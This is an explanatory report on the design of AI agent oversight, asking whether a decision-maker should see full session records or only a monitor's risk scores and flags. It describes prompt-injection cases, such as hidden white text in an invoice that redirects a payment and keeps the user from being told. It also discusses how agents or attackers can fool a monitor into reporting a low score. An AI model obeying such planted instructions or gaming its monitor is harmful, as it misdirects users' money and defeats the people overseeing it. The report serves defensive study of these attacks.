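# Should AI oversight decision-makers see raw evidence or only summarized risk signals?

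## How oversight is split between a monitor and a decision-maker

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. It can send email, run commands, edit files or move money, and the model sees the result of each step before choosing the next. Because these steps have effects outside the chat, developers often add a check before an agent's proposed actions are carried out. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, calls this real-time failure detection, in which automated systems monitor the agent as it works, flag anomalies, and then halt the agent or bring in a person.

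Oversight usually has two parts. A monitor examines the agent's behaviour and judges how risky it is. A decision-maker acts on that judgement by allowing the action, blocking it, or escalating it to a person or a stronger checker. The decision-maker may be a few lines of code, another model, or a person. A log records what the agent proposed and how the monitor and decision-maker responded. How much of the monitor's evidence the decision-maker should see is a disputed design choice.

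Suppose a small firm asks its agent to pay this month's invoice from the electrician. The agent searches the inbox, opens the invoice and proposes to send £1,450 to the account named in the email. Before the payment is made, the monitor reviews the proposal and the rest of the session. It finds that the firm has never paid this account, and that the email ends with a line of white text on a white background. The line tells any AI assistant that the bank details have changed and that it should not bother the user about it. The monitor reports a high risk. The decision-maker, here a simple rule, holds the payment and asks the bookkeeper whether to approve it. The log records the proposal, the monitor's report, the rule that triggered the hold and the bookkeeper's answer.

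The white line is a prompt injection, which is text planted in material a model reads to make the model follow someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. This works because language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data, and instead treat the whole prompt as text from which to predict more text. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix. The monitor and the decision-maker may also be language models, in which case any raw text either one reads can contain a prompt injection aimed at it.

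### Five forms of report

The monitor in the invoice case could have passed on a lot or very little. The table runs from most to least.

| Form of report | What the decision-maker receives |
|---|---|
| Whole record | The user's request, the agent's own text, every tool call, the full email including the white line, and the proposed payment |
| Filtered record | The request and the tool calls: search inbox, open message, pay £1,450 to an account ending 4471. A fixed rule has removed the email and the agent's text |
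| Written summary with excerpts | A note that the agent is about to pay an unfamiliar account, that the account number comes from an email, and that the email contains an instruction to AI assistants, with the white line quoted |
| Score with flags | Risk score 0.82. New payee: yes. Prompt injection: yes. Possible data leak: no |
| Bare yes or no | Block |

The whole record is raw evidence. The filtered record and the excerpts are both selected evidence, but a fixed rule determines what stays in the filtered record, while the monitor chooses the excerpts. Scores, flags and bare verdicts are risk signals.

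A less detailed format can keep something important that a more detailed one drops. Here, the filtered record happens to leave out the one line that explains the case, while the summary includes it. From the score and flags, the bookkeeper learns that something is wrong and roughly what kind of thing, but can't check whether, for example, the "injection" was a clumsy email footer asking AI tools not to train on the message.

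Versions of all these forms exist. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) assume that each alert sends the recorded session to an analyst. *AgentTrust* (2026) defines a mixed report with a verdict (allow, warn, block or review), a risk level on a five-step scale, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a written explanation.

OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation includes a complete sample of output that consists only of scores and flags. Given a still from a war film, the model returns an overall flag of "true", a flagged violence score of 0.86, an unflagged graphic-violence score of 0.38, and scores below 0.003 in eleven other categories. The output does not include the picture. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

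In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study a monitor that raises an alarm the first time a safety signal drops below a set level. The alarm may stop the model, trigger a stronger checker or bring in a person.

### What the monitor reads and what it passes on

A designer can separately limit what the monitor may read and what it may pass on to the decision-maker. For example, a monitor could read the entire session and report only one number, or read a small part of the session and forward everything it read.

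AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released and Abbasi and colleagues tested, limits both its input and its output. A language model receives the user's original request and the steps taken so far, then answers yes or no to whether the newest step serves an aim the user never gave. It doesn't receive tool outputs, so in the invoice case it would never read the white line. The classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives neither tool outputs nor the agent's own text.

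Some monitors read data that would be useless to a decision-maker. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The full evidence behind a probe's score is a long list of numbers that no bookkeeper could interpret, so a person who wants to check an alarm needs the session record, which the probe may never have used.

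If a monitor judges better without seeing the agent's excuses, that is a reason to filter the monitor's input, but not necessarily to show less to the person reviewing the alarm.

### Two designs in which rules act on scores

Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a machine-readable file that travels with an agent and lists what it may do, what it may not do and what it must escalate. One worked example covers an agent that makes bank payments. The agent may go ahead only if all of these hold:

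- the customer has passed the identity check
- the risk score is below 0.70
- the trust level of the device is at least 0.5
- there is no match on a sanctions list
- the amount is 2,000 or less
- the payee is not new.

A payment goes to a supervisor if its risk score is 0.70 or more. It also goes to a supervisor if it is a first payment of 1,000 or more to a payee, the device has a low trust level, the location doesn't match, or screening the recipient gives a middling result. A third rule refuses the payment if the identity check or a tamper check fails, there is a sanctions match, or the account looks like a money mule's.

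If the monitor missed the white line in the electrician's invoice and gave a score of 0.30, these rules would still send the payment to a supervisor, because £1,450 to a new payee meets the escalation rule whatever the score. The other conditions therefore provide some protection against a bad score. A risk score can stop the agent from deciding alone, but under the printed rules no score is high enough to refuse a payment. The rules don't specify what the supervisor sees when the case arrives.

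SkillGate gives the score more power. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGate*, built it to screen skill files, which are instruction documents that people download to teach a coding agent a new task. A malicious one can tell the agent to steal passwords. SkillGate first searches each file for 530 suspicious patterns. A file with no match passes without further checks. For the rest, the program cuts out up to 20 windows of text around the matches, with 500 characters on either side, and gives these excerpts to a language model along with the file's name and some metadata. The model returns a verdict of safe, suspicious or malicious, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Fixed rules do the rest:

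| Verdict | Confidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.7 or more | Block |
| Suspicious | 0.5 or more | Quarantine for a person to review |
| Suspicious | below 0.5 | Warn |
| Safe | any | Allow |

The published defaults don't cover, for example, a malicious verdict at 0.6. Gaps like this appear when a rule uses only two fields.

On a test set of 1,650 files, 150 of them malicious, SkillGate caught 76.9% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones. When Yang and colleagues gave the same model every file in full, without a pattern search first, it caught 80.4% and wrongly flagged 1.76%. The rise in false flags is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. In both versions, the rules that turn the verdict into an action do not take the file as input.

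### Thresholds and calibration

A threshold is the score at which the decision-maker changes its action, such as the 0.70 in the banking rules. Lowering it catches more dangerous cases but also stops more harmless ones. When Yang and colleagues lowered SkillGate's threshold from 0.70 to about 0.14, it caught 82.4% of malicious files, up from 76.9%, and flagged 1.33% of harmless files, up from 1.13%.

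When a monitor reports only yes or no, its threshold is already set and the decision-maker cannot change it. A score lets the decision-maker set the threshold, but only if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a safety classifier that reasons before it answers and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so in practice it still reports a yes or no.

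People also want to read a score as a probability, which requires the score to be calibrated. About 70% of the cases scored 0.7, for example, should turn out to be dangerous. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. If a classifier is 90% confident across a bin and right 70% of the time, that bin has a gap of 20 percentage points.

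Asking a monitor for calibrated scores does not guarantee them, and neither does choosing an accurate classifier. The prompt in *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tells the monitor to treat its suspicion score, from 0 to 100, as the probability that the agent did something unethical, but whether the scores work as probabilities has to be tested separately. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, gave less reliable confidence estimates than a competitor. Calibration can also lapse, and OpenAI warns developers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

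### Why most flags can be false

At a given threshold, a monitor has a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags, and a false negative rate, which is the share of dangerous cases it lets through. A decision-maker who receives a flag most needs to know the chance that the flagged case is dangerous, and neither rate gives that.

Take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The monitor catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

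| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,089 flagged actions, 90 are dangerous, or about one in twelve. The flags are still useful, since a flagged action is about 80 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. But the flag alone is not enough to tell the 90 dangerous actions from the 999 harmless ones. A rule that blocks every flagged action will block the harmless ones too, and a person who spends five minutes on each flag will need about 91 hours.

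Abbasi and colleagues give the general formula. If p is the share of cases that are dangerous, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are real = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

When few sessions are hijacked, the share of flags that are real depends mostly on how often the monitor flags harmless sessions. In a test on recorded agent sessions, the monitor AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones when it ran on an open Llama model. When it ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones. The two versions catch nearly the same share of attacks, but if 2% of sessions are hijacked, about one flag in ten is real with the Llama model and about one in three with Claude.

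Published tests tend to hide this, because they contain far more attacks than ordinary use would. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports on a detector of failed runs whose flags are correct at least 97% of the time on test data in which 87% of runs fail. That figure is expected to fall to 25% where 5% of runs fail, and to 6% where 1% do.

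False flags also add up over a long task. At a false-flag rate of 1% per action, a harmless task of fifty actions has a nearly 40% chance of at least one false flag if errors are independent. Gao gets 40% from a 5% rate and ten chances. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the chance slightly. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found a flag in 59% of episodes, compared with the 69% expected if flags were independent.

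The meaning of a risk score also depends on how common dangerous cases are. Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the cases are dangerous, so a score of 0.7 means the odds of danger are 7 to 3. If the same monitor is used where only one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and it responds to dangerous and harmless cases exactly as before, a case that scored 0.7 in the test will still score 0.7, but the odds of danger will be 7 to 2,997, a chance of about one in 430.

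So the decision-maker needs some way to deal with the 999, and there are three broad positions on what the monitor should send. The first is to send only scores and flags, with rules fixed in advance for acting on them, because raw evidence can expose the decision-maker to planted instructions and persuasive excuses. The second is to send the full evidence, because a decision-maker who sees only a number cannot tell a real danger from the monitor's mistake. The third is a compromise in which the monitor sends enough evidence to check the alarm but leaves out most of what could mislead or overwhelm the decision-maker.

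## The case for passing only scores and flags

Two arguments, one from computer security and one from economics, support sending the decision-maker only scores and flags. The security argument is that a language model can't follow planted instructions it never reads. The economic argument is that a decision-maker who sees all the evidence can't credibly promise to give little weight to the parts that are easy to fake. Combining those parts into a score makes the promise believable.

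### Keeping planted text away from the model that acts

The security argument grew out of *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. A quarantined model has no tools and reads emails, web pages and anything else an outsider might have written. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, sits between them.

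Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that label. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and shows it to the user when the privileged model sends a command to display $VAR2. The privileged model never receives the email's text. If the email contains an instruction for AI assistants to empty the inbox, the instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything.

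A decision-maker can't work with labels alone, because it has to act on what the email contains. Willison allowed one exception that solves this. If the quarantined model sorts a text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can pass on the output after checking that it is one of those categories. A monitor that reports only scores and flags applies this exception to oversight. The monitor reads the untrusted session but can't act. Software checks the monitor's output, and the decision-maker, which can act, sees only the values that pass.

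In the electrician's invoice example, a language model deciding from the email itself would also read the white line, and might dismiss a correct alarm because of it. A report of "risk 0.82, new payee yes, prompt injection yes" contains no instructions for the model to follow.

A written summary doesn't give the same protection as scores and flags. Willison warned that a model that has read a planted instruction may repeat it in its own output, word for word or altered, so the privileged model should never read free text from the quarantined one. He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection.

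### How much a report can carry

Later designs specify which outputs are safe to pass. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model send whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the designer has vetted, but not free text. Prompt injection succeeded against none of the three test systems they built on this principle.

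One of the three is a shopping agent that must consider customer reviews, any of which might contain planted instructions. The quarantined model turns each review into two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model sees the median of each and the number of reviews. Another system fixes software bugs. Its quarantined model reads the bug report and returns a bug category from a fixed list, the position of the suspect file in a numbered list of files, and line numbers. Software then converts the position back into a file name. A monitor could similarly point a reviewer to, say, step 14 of the session without quoting anything.

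*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks types of output by how much information they can hold. A yes-or-no value holds one bit, a choice from a list holds a little more, and free text has no limit. A security policy can then let a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted material trigger a consequential action, but refuse free text drawn from the same material. With a yes-or-no answer, the untrusted material can influence the action by at most one bit.

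The same counting works for a risk report. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 levels, and eight yes-or-no flags have 2⁸ = 256 combinations:

101 × 256 = 25,856 possible reports

log₂(25,856) ≈ 14.7 bits

That is slightly more than three lower-case letters can encode, since they form 17,576 possible strings. A designer could in principle list every possible report and decide in advance what the decision-maker does with each.

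It is easy to exceed this limit by accident. A score sent as an unrounded 64-bit decimal can hold several times as much information as the whole report above. The total also grows with each report, so if a decision-maker keeps fifty in view over a long task, they could carry about 730 bits, enough for about 90 characters of plain text. The numbers could do harm only if they reached a model that decodes them into words, which a simple threshold rule never does. Still, this risk is why Jacob and colleagues cap the length of the lists that their quarantined model can return. Rounding the score to a few levels is another easy precaution.

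A free-text "reason" field removes the limit. A decision-making model could safely read most of the mixed report in *AgentTrust*, but the written explanation comes from a model that may have read planted text. The designer can replace the explanation with a reason code from a fixed list, or log it without showing it to the decision-making model.

*SPA* (2026), a system for securing agents that keep working across many requests, uses a strict version of this approach. Its quarantined model must return exactly one structured record, with no commentary or extra fields, and the software interface enforces the format. If the model can't do the task from the material it has, it returns a failure value where the format provides one. A monitor's report also needs a failure value, because a monitor that can't judge a case would otherwise have to report uncertainty as a middling score, which the decision-maker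 would read as a middling risk.

### Misleading the monitor still works

Passing only scores and flags doesn't stop anyone from deceiving the monitor. Deceiving it still changes the score, and the decision-maker then acts on a report that is correctly formatted but wrong. Jacob and colleagues put such deception outside the scope of their defence.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) hold as a general rule that once a model has read untrusted input, the system's design must make it impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. For a system that screens job applicants, they suggest giving each résumé to a separate, isolated model that scores it against set criteria, and then ranking the applicants by score. An applicant who plants instructions in a résumé can't lower a rival's score or control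 the ranking step. The applicant can still raise their own score, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept partly because a particularly good-looking résumé would do the same.

That reassurance does not apply well to the oversight of agents, because an attacker who wants one payment of £1,450 to go through needs only one low score and doesn't need to give further orders.

The value of passing only scores and flags depends on what the decision-maker can do. If it can write emails, edit files and call other tools, text planted by an attacker could trigger any of these actions, and passing only scores and flags removes nearly all of that danger. If it can only allow, block or escalate, the worst outcome is a wrongful "allow", which a fooled monitor can also cause. The restriction still helps somewhat here, because an attacker can't bypass the monitor and target the decision-maker directly.

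Willison's design had a weakness of this kind. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in 2025 and built a system called CaMeL to address it (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address. If someone has tampered with the notes, it may return the wrong one. The privileged model never sees the address, so it carries out its plan correctly but sends the document to the wrong place.

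In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program before any untrusted data comes in. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Because Bob's address came from the notes, the interpreter marks it as untrusted. If a security policy allows email only to trusted recipients, the interpreter stops and asks the user. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL blocks nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a test set for prompt injection, and completes a comparable share of ordinary tasks. However, somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who face too many approval requests may start approving everything.

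CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, but it weakens the case for hiding evidence. Its decision-maker is the interpreter, which handles the actual address and the address's history. This is safe because the interpreter is ordinary code that compares values and doesn't follow instructions written in English. The security argument for passing only scores and flags therefore applies fully only when the decision-maker is a language model. It applies to people to the extent that planted text can persuade them, and hardly at all to a fixed rule.

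### Marking off untrusted text

A simpler approach lets the model read the untrusted text but marks it off from the instructions. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, calls this channel separation. His software puts each résumé between markers, deletes any copies of those markers from the résumé so that an applicant can't close the section early, and tells the model never to follow instructions inside it. Before this, three filters remove text that a browser wouldn't display, clean up disguised characters, and redact phrases that look like instructions.

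Barach tested this on 104 synthetic résumés, 72 of which contained planted instructions:

| Defence | Share of attacks that changed the result |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Three filters, no markers | 16.7% |
| Markers, no filters | 0% |
| Filters and markers | 0% |

The zeros are weak evidence about real models because the screener in the test was a simulation that Barach programmed to ignore instructions between the markers. He acknowledges this and expects a real model to respect the markers only partially. This kind of channel separation relies on the model to ignore instructions in the text it reads, whereas a score-only channel withholds the text.

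The results from Barach's detector are more useful for designing flags. It caught all 64 résumés in which the planted text was hidden or disguised, for example as white text or with invisible characters, and raised no false alarms on the 32 clean ones. It missed four of the eight in which the text was in plain view. Hidden text is suspicious whatever its content, so simple code can flag it, and no wording can change the result. The sample is small, though, and Barach wrote both the attacks and the detector.

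Barach also cites a study of about 200,000 real résumés, roughly 1% of which contained hidden injections. The study found that made-up qualifications can work more reliably than planted instructions, because many screening systems convert résumés into structured fields before scoring them. A false claim of ten years' experience passes through even a channel that carries only numbers.

### Why a decision-maker might gain from seeing less

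The economic argument starts from the problem that people game their scores. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2024) mainly has credit scores in mind, but the three players in his model correspond fairly well to those in AI oversight. A sender with some hidden quality wants a favourable decision. An intermediary observes several features of the sender and combines them into a score, and a receiver sees the score and makes the decision. In oversight, the sender is the agent or whoever is steering it, the hidden quality is how safe the proposed action is, the intermediary is the monitor, and the receiver is the decision-maker.

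The order of moves is:

1. The intermediary announces a scoring rule and binds itself to it.
2. The sender, who knows the rule, distorts each feature as far as it pays to.
3. The intermediary observes the distorted features and computes the score.
4. The receiver sees the score, but none of the features, and decides.

Each feature has a natural level η, to which the sender adds a distortion d, so the intermediary observes x = η + d. The receiver wants the decision y to match the true quality θ, and loses (y − θ)² when it doesn't. The intermediary wants the same thing. The sender wants y to be high, but has to pay for the distortion:

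sender's payoff = y − ½ × (d₁²/δ₁ + d₂²/δ₂ + …)

Here δ is the sender's distortion ability for each feature. The higher it is, the cheaper it is to fake that feature.

Ball looks at rules that add up the features with fixed weights, y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and so on. When the sender has already distorted a feature by d, one more unit of distortion raises the decision by the feature's weight b, but the distortion itself lowers the sender's payoff by d/δ. The sender therefore stops at d = b × δ, so doubling a feature's weight doubles the distortion.

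Faking doesn't reduce accuracy if everyone is equally good at it, because the receiver can subtract the known amount. But when ability varies, the receiver can't tell whether a high reading came from a safe action or a skilled faker.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example come from solving Ball's equations directly for a case invented for this report, because his theorems comparing the weights of individual features assume that every feature is both noisy and open to faking.

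Feature 1 is the agent's own account of its action. An undistorted account matches the action's safety exactly, but agents can make the action sound safer than it is, and their ability to do so has a variance of 1. Feature 2 is the payee's history with the bank. Agents can't alter it, but it predicts safety only roughly, with an error variance of 1. Safety also has a variance of 1, and safety, the ability to distort, and the error in Feature 2 are uncorrelated.

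The decision-maker's mean squared error is 1 with no information and 0.5 with the payee's history alone. The agent's account reduces the error to 0 if nobody fakes it. But if the decision-maker gives the account full weight and agents respond by faking it, the error goes back up to 1.

For any pair of weights,

mean squared error = (1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₁⁴ + b₂²

The first term is the error from responding too weakly to real differences in safety. The second term comes from faking. It contains b₁ to the fourth power because a higher weight both encourages faking and lets more of it into the decision. The third term comes from noise in the payee's history.

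| What the decision-maker sees | Weight on agent's account | Weight on payee's history | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, free to decide | 0.590 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Only the best possible score | 0.522 | 0.285 | 0.193 |
| Both features, but must follow a rule fixed in advance | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.1875 |

The decision-maker in the first row would like to use the weights in the second. Suppose it sees both features and announces weights of 0.522 and 0.285. If agents believed the announcement, they would fake less, and their accounts would become more reliable. Once the accounts arrived, the decision-maker could cut its error from 0.193 to 0.176 by trusting them more than it had announced, with weights of about 0.65 and 0.18. Agents can foresee this, so they don't believe the announcement and keep faking. The weights settle at those in the first row, because only those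 give the decision-maker no reason to change them afterwards.

A score avoids this by combining the features into one number. A receiver who sees only the total can't tell how much of it came from the agent's account, and so can't shift weight towards the account. The score must be right on average, or the receiver would rescale it, so the best score gives the account less weight than it deserves given all the features and gives the payee's history more.

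The rule in the third row does even better, although it hides nothing. The decision-maker must follow it, so it doesn't have to look right to them afterwards. A decision-maker who saw only the rule's output and could adjust it would want to stretch it by about 9%.

So the gain comes from commitment, and hiding the features partly substitutes for it. In this example, hiding them achieves about 70% of what a binding rule would. Ball proves a general version of this for his model. If the ability to distort varies independently enough across features, a binding rule always loses less information to faking than the best score does, and the best score never loses more than full disclosure does.

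The example also shows that ignoring a feature just because someone can fake it increases error. A monitor that never receives the agent's account relies on the payee's history, which gives an error of 0.5. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code leaves out the agent's own text, and the security argument may justify that. Under Ball's model, though, it is better to give such material a low weight than to discard it.

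### Commitment with and without hiding

The role of commitment is clearest with a single feature, because a linear score based on one feature reveals that feature and so hides nothing. If the example leaves out the payee's history, a decision-maker not bound by a rule gives the agent's account a weight of 0.68 and has an error of 0.318, whether it sees the account directly or through a score. A binding rule would lower the weight to 0.59 and the error to 0.289.

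Frankel and Kartik (2020), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this one-feature case and find that the best binding rule always gives the data less weight than the designer would choose after seeing them. The designer loses accuracy in two ways, because faking destroys some information and because the designer may use the remaining information badly. At the weight a designer would settle on without a binding rule, the second loss is zero. Reducing that weight slightly lowers the first loss by more than it raises the second, so the total loss always falls. If faking ability is unrelated to the quality of interest, the best binding weight is between 79% and 100% of the weight chosen without a binding rule, and it is nearer 79% when the data are very easy to fake.

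Crémer (1995), an older paper that Ball cites, showed that an employer may prefer a less accurate way of monitoring a worker, because knowing less makes it easier to stick to the original contract. Roughly, an employer who could see that a failure was bad luck would be tempted to excuse it, and a worker who expected to be excused would have less reason to try. Frankel and Kartik assume that the designer can make a binding promise while still seeing the data. Crémer's employer can't make such a promise, so the next best option is not to know.

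Which of these is closer to AI oversight depends on the decision-maker. Code with fixed weights is already a commitment, at least until someone edits it, and it can take in as many features as the designer likes. For example, the bank payment rules in *Policy Cards* check the amount and the payee as well as the risk score. A person who can see the full record and has the authority to override is in the first row of the table, as is a language model that the developer has told to use its judgement. For them, a score may be the only practical way to stop a persuasive account from getting more weight than it should under the policy.

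This argument has limits. The best score in the example reduces the error by only 6%, and other numbers would give different results. The model also assumes that senders know the weights and respond to them. That assumption fits an attacker who probes the same system repeatedly, or an agent whose training has rewarded it for passing the monitor, but not an agent that makes an honest mistake, since nobody has shaped the evidence to suit the rule. In that case, by Blackwell's theorem, extra information can't hurt a decision-maker that uses it well.

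Ball's receiver also picks a point on a continuous scale using a linear rule, while most oversight systems allow or block at a threshold. But he cites models of yes-or-no decisions in which the decision-maker can benefit from committing to a threshold that looks wrong afterwards, so the basic idea seems to apply to thresholds too. Ball also describes a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues (2023), in which a decision rule designed with manipulation in mind did better than one trained without regard to it. That result supports planning for manipulation and sticking to the plan, but the experiment didn't test whether hiding the evidence from the decision-maker helps.

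### Speed, uniformity and privacy

Comparing a score with a threshold takes almost no time, whereas a second model or a person would have to reread the session. This saves the most time when the monitor is also simple. Barach's detector scans a short résumé in about a third of a millisecond, and he estimates that his whole defence takes between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the time the screening model takes. If the monitor is a large language model, the first reading is still slow, and passing only a score saves just the second reading.

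A fixed rule also treats cases with the same score and flags the same way, regardless of who is on duty or how well the agent has explained its reasons. The value of this depends on how consistent the scores are. If the monitor gives the same payment 0.68 on one run and 0.72 on the next, a threshold of 0.70 produces opposite outcomes.

Passing only scores and flags can also protect privacy. Debenedetti and colleagues point out, in a passage Willison quotes, that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine, so the company hosting the privileged model never sees the user's files or emails. A firm could likewise run a monitor on its own computers and send only scores and flags to an outside oversight service. The number of bits in each report then limits leaks as well as attacks. An eight-digit bank account number takes about 26.6 bits, so it would not fit in one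 14.7-bit report but would fit in two.

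## The case for showing the full evidence

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that a summary of evidence is never more useful than the evidence itself, provided the reader reasons correctly and reading takes no time or effort. A risk score computed from a session record is such a summary, so under those conditions a decision-maker acting alone never does worse with the record than with the score.

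### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell compared sources of evidence, which he called experiments. An experiment gives the probability of each observation in each possible state of the world, such as "this action is dangerous" and "this action is harmless". One experiment is a garbling of another if someone could produce its observations by processing the other's, with or without added randomness, and without any other information about the true state.

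An online lecture, QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, writes this as a matrix equation. Let μ be a table of probabilities for the full evidence, with one row per state and one column per observation, and let ν be the same kind of table for the score. The score is a garbling of the evidence if

ν = μQ

where Q gives the probability that each piece of evidence leads to each score. According to the theorem, such a Q exists if and only if every decision-maker can expect to do at least as well with μ as with ν, whatever their prior beliefs, options and costs.

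Someone who holds the full evidence can do at least as well as someone who sees only the score, because they can run the monitor on the evidence and follow whatever rule they would have used for the score. The converse is harder to prove: if the score is not a garbling of the evidence, the score is better for some decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the first claim in general and the converse for questions with two possible states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the result to sources with infinitely many possible observations.

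QuantEcon's numbers make a convenient example. Suppose half of the actions that reach a monitor are dangerous, and that the logs look like this:

| What the log shows | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear warning signs | 60% | 10% |
| Ambiguous signs | 30% | 30% |
| No warning signs | 10% | 60% |

The monitor reports "high" when there are clear signs of danger, "low" when there are none, and one of the two at random when the signs are ambiguous. A "high" then means a 75% chance of danger and a "low" means 25%. Someone reading the log would estimate 86% for clear signs, 50% for ambiguous signs and 14% for no signs.

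How much a decision-maker loses by seeing only the report depends on the relative harm of the two possible mistakes. If a missed danger is as bad as a wrongful block, the best rule is wrong in a quarter of cases with either the report or the log, so nothing is lost. Suppose instead that a missed danger is four times as bad. The decision-maker should then block any action with more than a 20% chance of danger. Even a "low" rating means a 25% chance, so they block everything, which makes the report useless. The average harm per action is then half that of a wrongful block. A decision-maker with the log can safely allow the actions with no warning signs, which reduces the average harm to 0.4 of a wrongful block.

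The theorem ranks two sources only when one is computed from the other. A probe's score is computed from the model's internal activations, not from the session record, so the theorem does not rank them and either could be more useful. Sending both is at least as good as sending one. According to the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a basic requirement for any ranking of sources is that seeing X and Y counts as more informative than seeing X alone.

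### Free reading, correct reasoning and no adaptation

The theorem assumes that reading takes no time or effort. In the example, reading the log prevents a tenth of a wrongful block per action. If a wrongful block wastes ten minutes of somebody's time, reading the log is worthwhile only if it takes less than a minute on average. QuantEcon describes Radner and Stiglitz's (1984) result that the first small amount of information is often worth almost nothing. A quick skim can therefore waste time even where a careful reading would be worthwhile.

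The theorem also assumes that the reader draws the right conclusions. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example in which a reader who doesn't is worse off for seeing the evidence. In an oversight version of it, allowing a harmless action gains 20, allowing a dangerous one loses 30, and blocking gains nothing, so allowing is worthwhile only if the chance that the action is harmless is above 3/5. Before reading the record, the decision-maker puts that chance at 1/2 and blocks. The record either proves the action dangerous or raises the chance that it is harmless to 9/16, so a correct reader still blocks. A reader who overreacts and raises the chance to 5/8 allows the action and loses 1.875 on average each time, whereas without the record they would have blocked it and lost nothing.

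Readers who underreact are safer. Their beliefs move in the right direction but not far enough, and on average they never do worse with some evidence than with none. But they can do worse with more evidence than with less. With the same gains and losses, suppose a coarse report puts the chance that an action is harmless at either 0 or 3/4. The full record splits the 3/4 cases into two equal groups, with chances of 5/8 and 7/8. Suppose also that a reader's beliefs move only half as far as they should. Given the coarse report, this reader allows all the 3/4 cases and gains 5 per action on average. Given the full record, the same reader wrongly blocks the 5/8 cases and gains only 4.58.

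Whitmeyer proves that this problem is widespread. For any reader who distorts the correct probability in the same way however the evidence arrives, there is some pair of sources where the less informative one serves that reader better. The only exception is a narrow kind of error on yes-or-no questions, an aversion to extreme beliefs. So the theorem gives no guarantee to a person or a language model with ordinary reasoning errors. But the score isn't necessarily better for them either, because such pairs may be rare in practice.

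The last condition is that nobody changes their behaviour because of what the decision-maker sees. Ball's model violates this condition because agents fake the features that carry weight. *When Public Signals Backfire* describes another violation. A sender decides whether to disclose information, and the receiver also sees a related public signal. A favourable signal makes silence look less suspicious, so the sender discloses less, and the receiver can end up knowing less than without the signal. A laboratory experiment confirmed the fall in disclosure. In oversight, an agent might not explain an odd payment if it knew that the decision-maker could see the payee's clean history. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, however, finds that a single mechanism leads senders to reveal more in some settings and less in others.

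### When a score loses nothing

A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything relevant to the decision. Blackwell showed in 1951 that every source of evidence has one. The list of probabilities that an observation supports, one for each possible state, allows exactly the same decisions as the observation itself. A decision-maker who knows that the chance of danger is 82% gains nothing by learning which log lines led to that figure.

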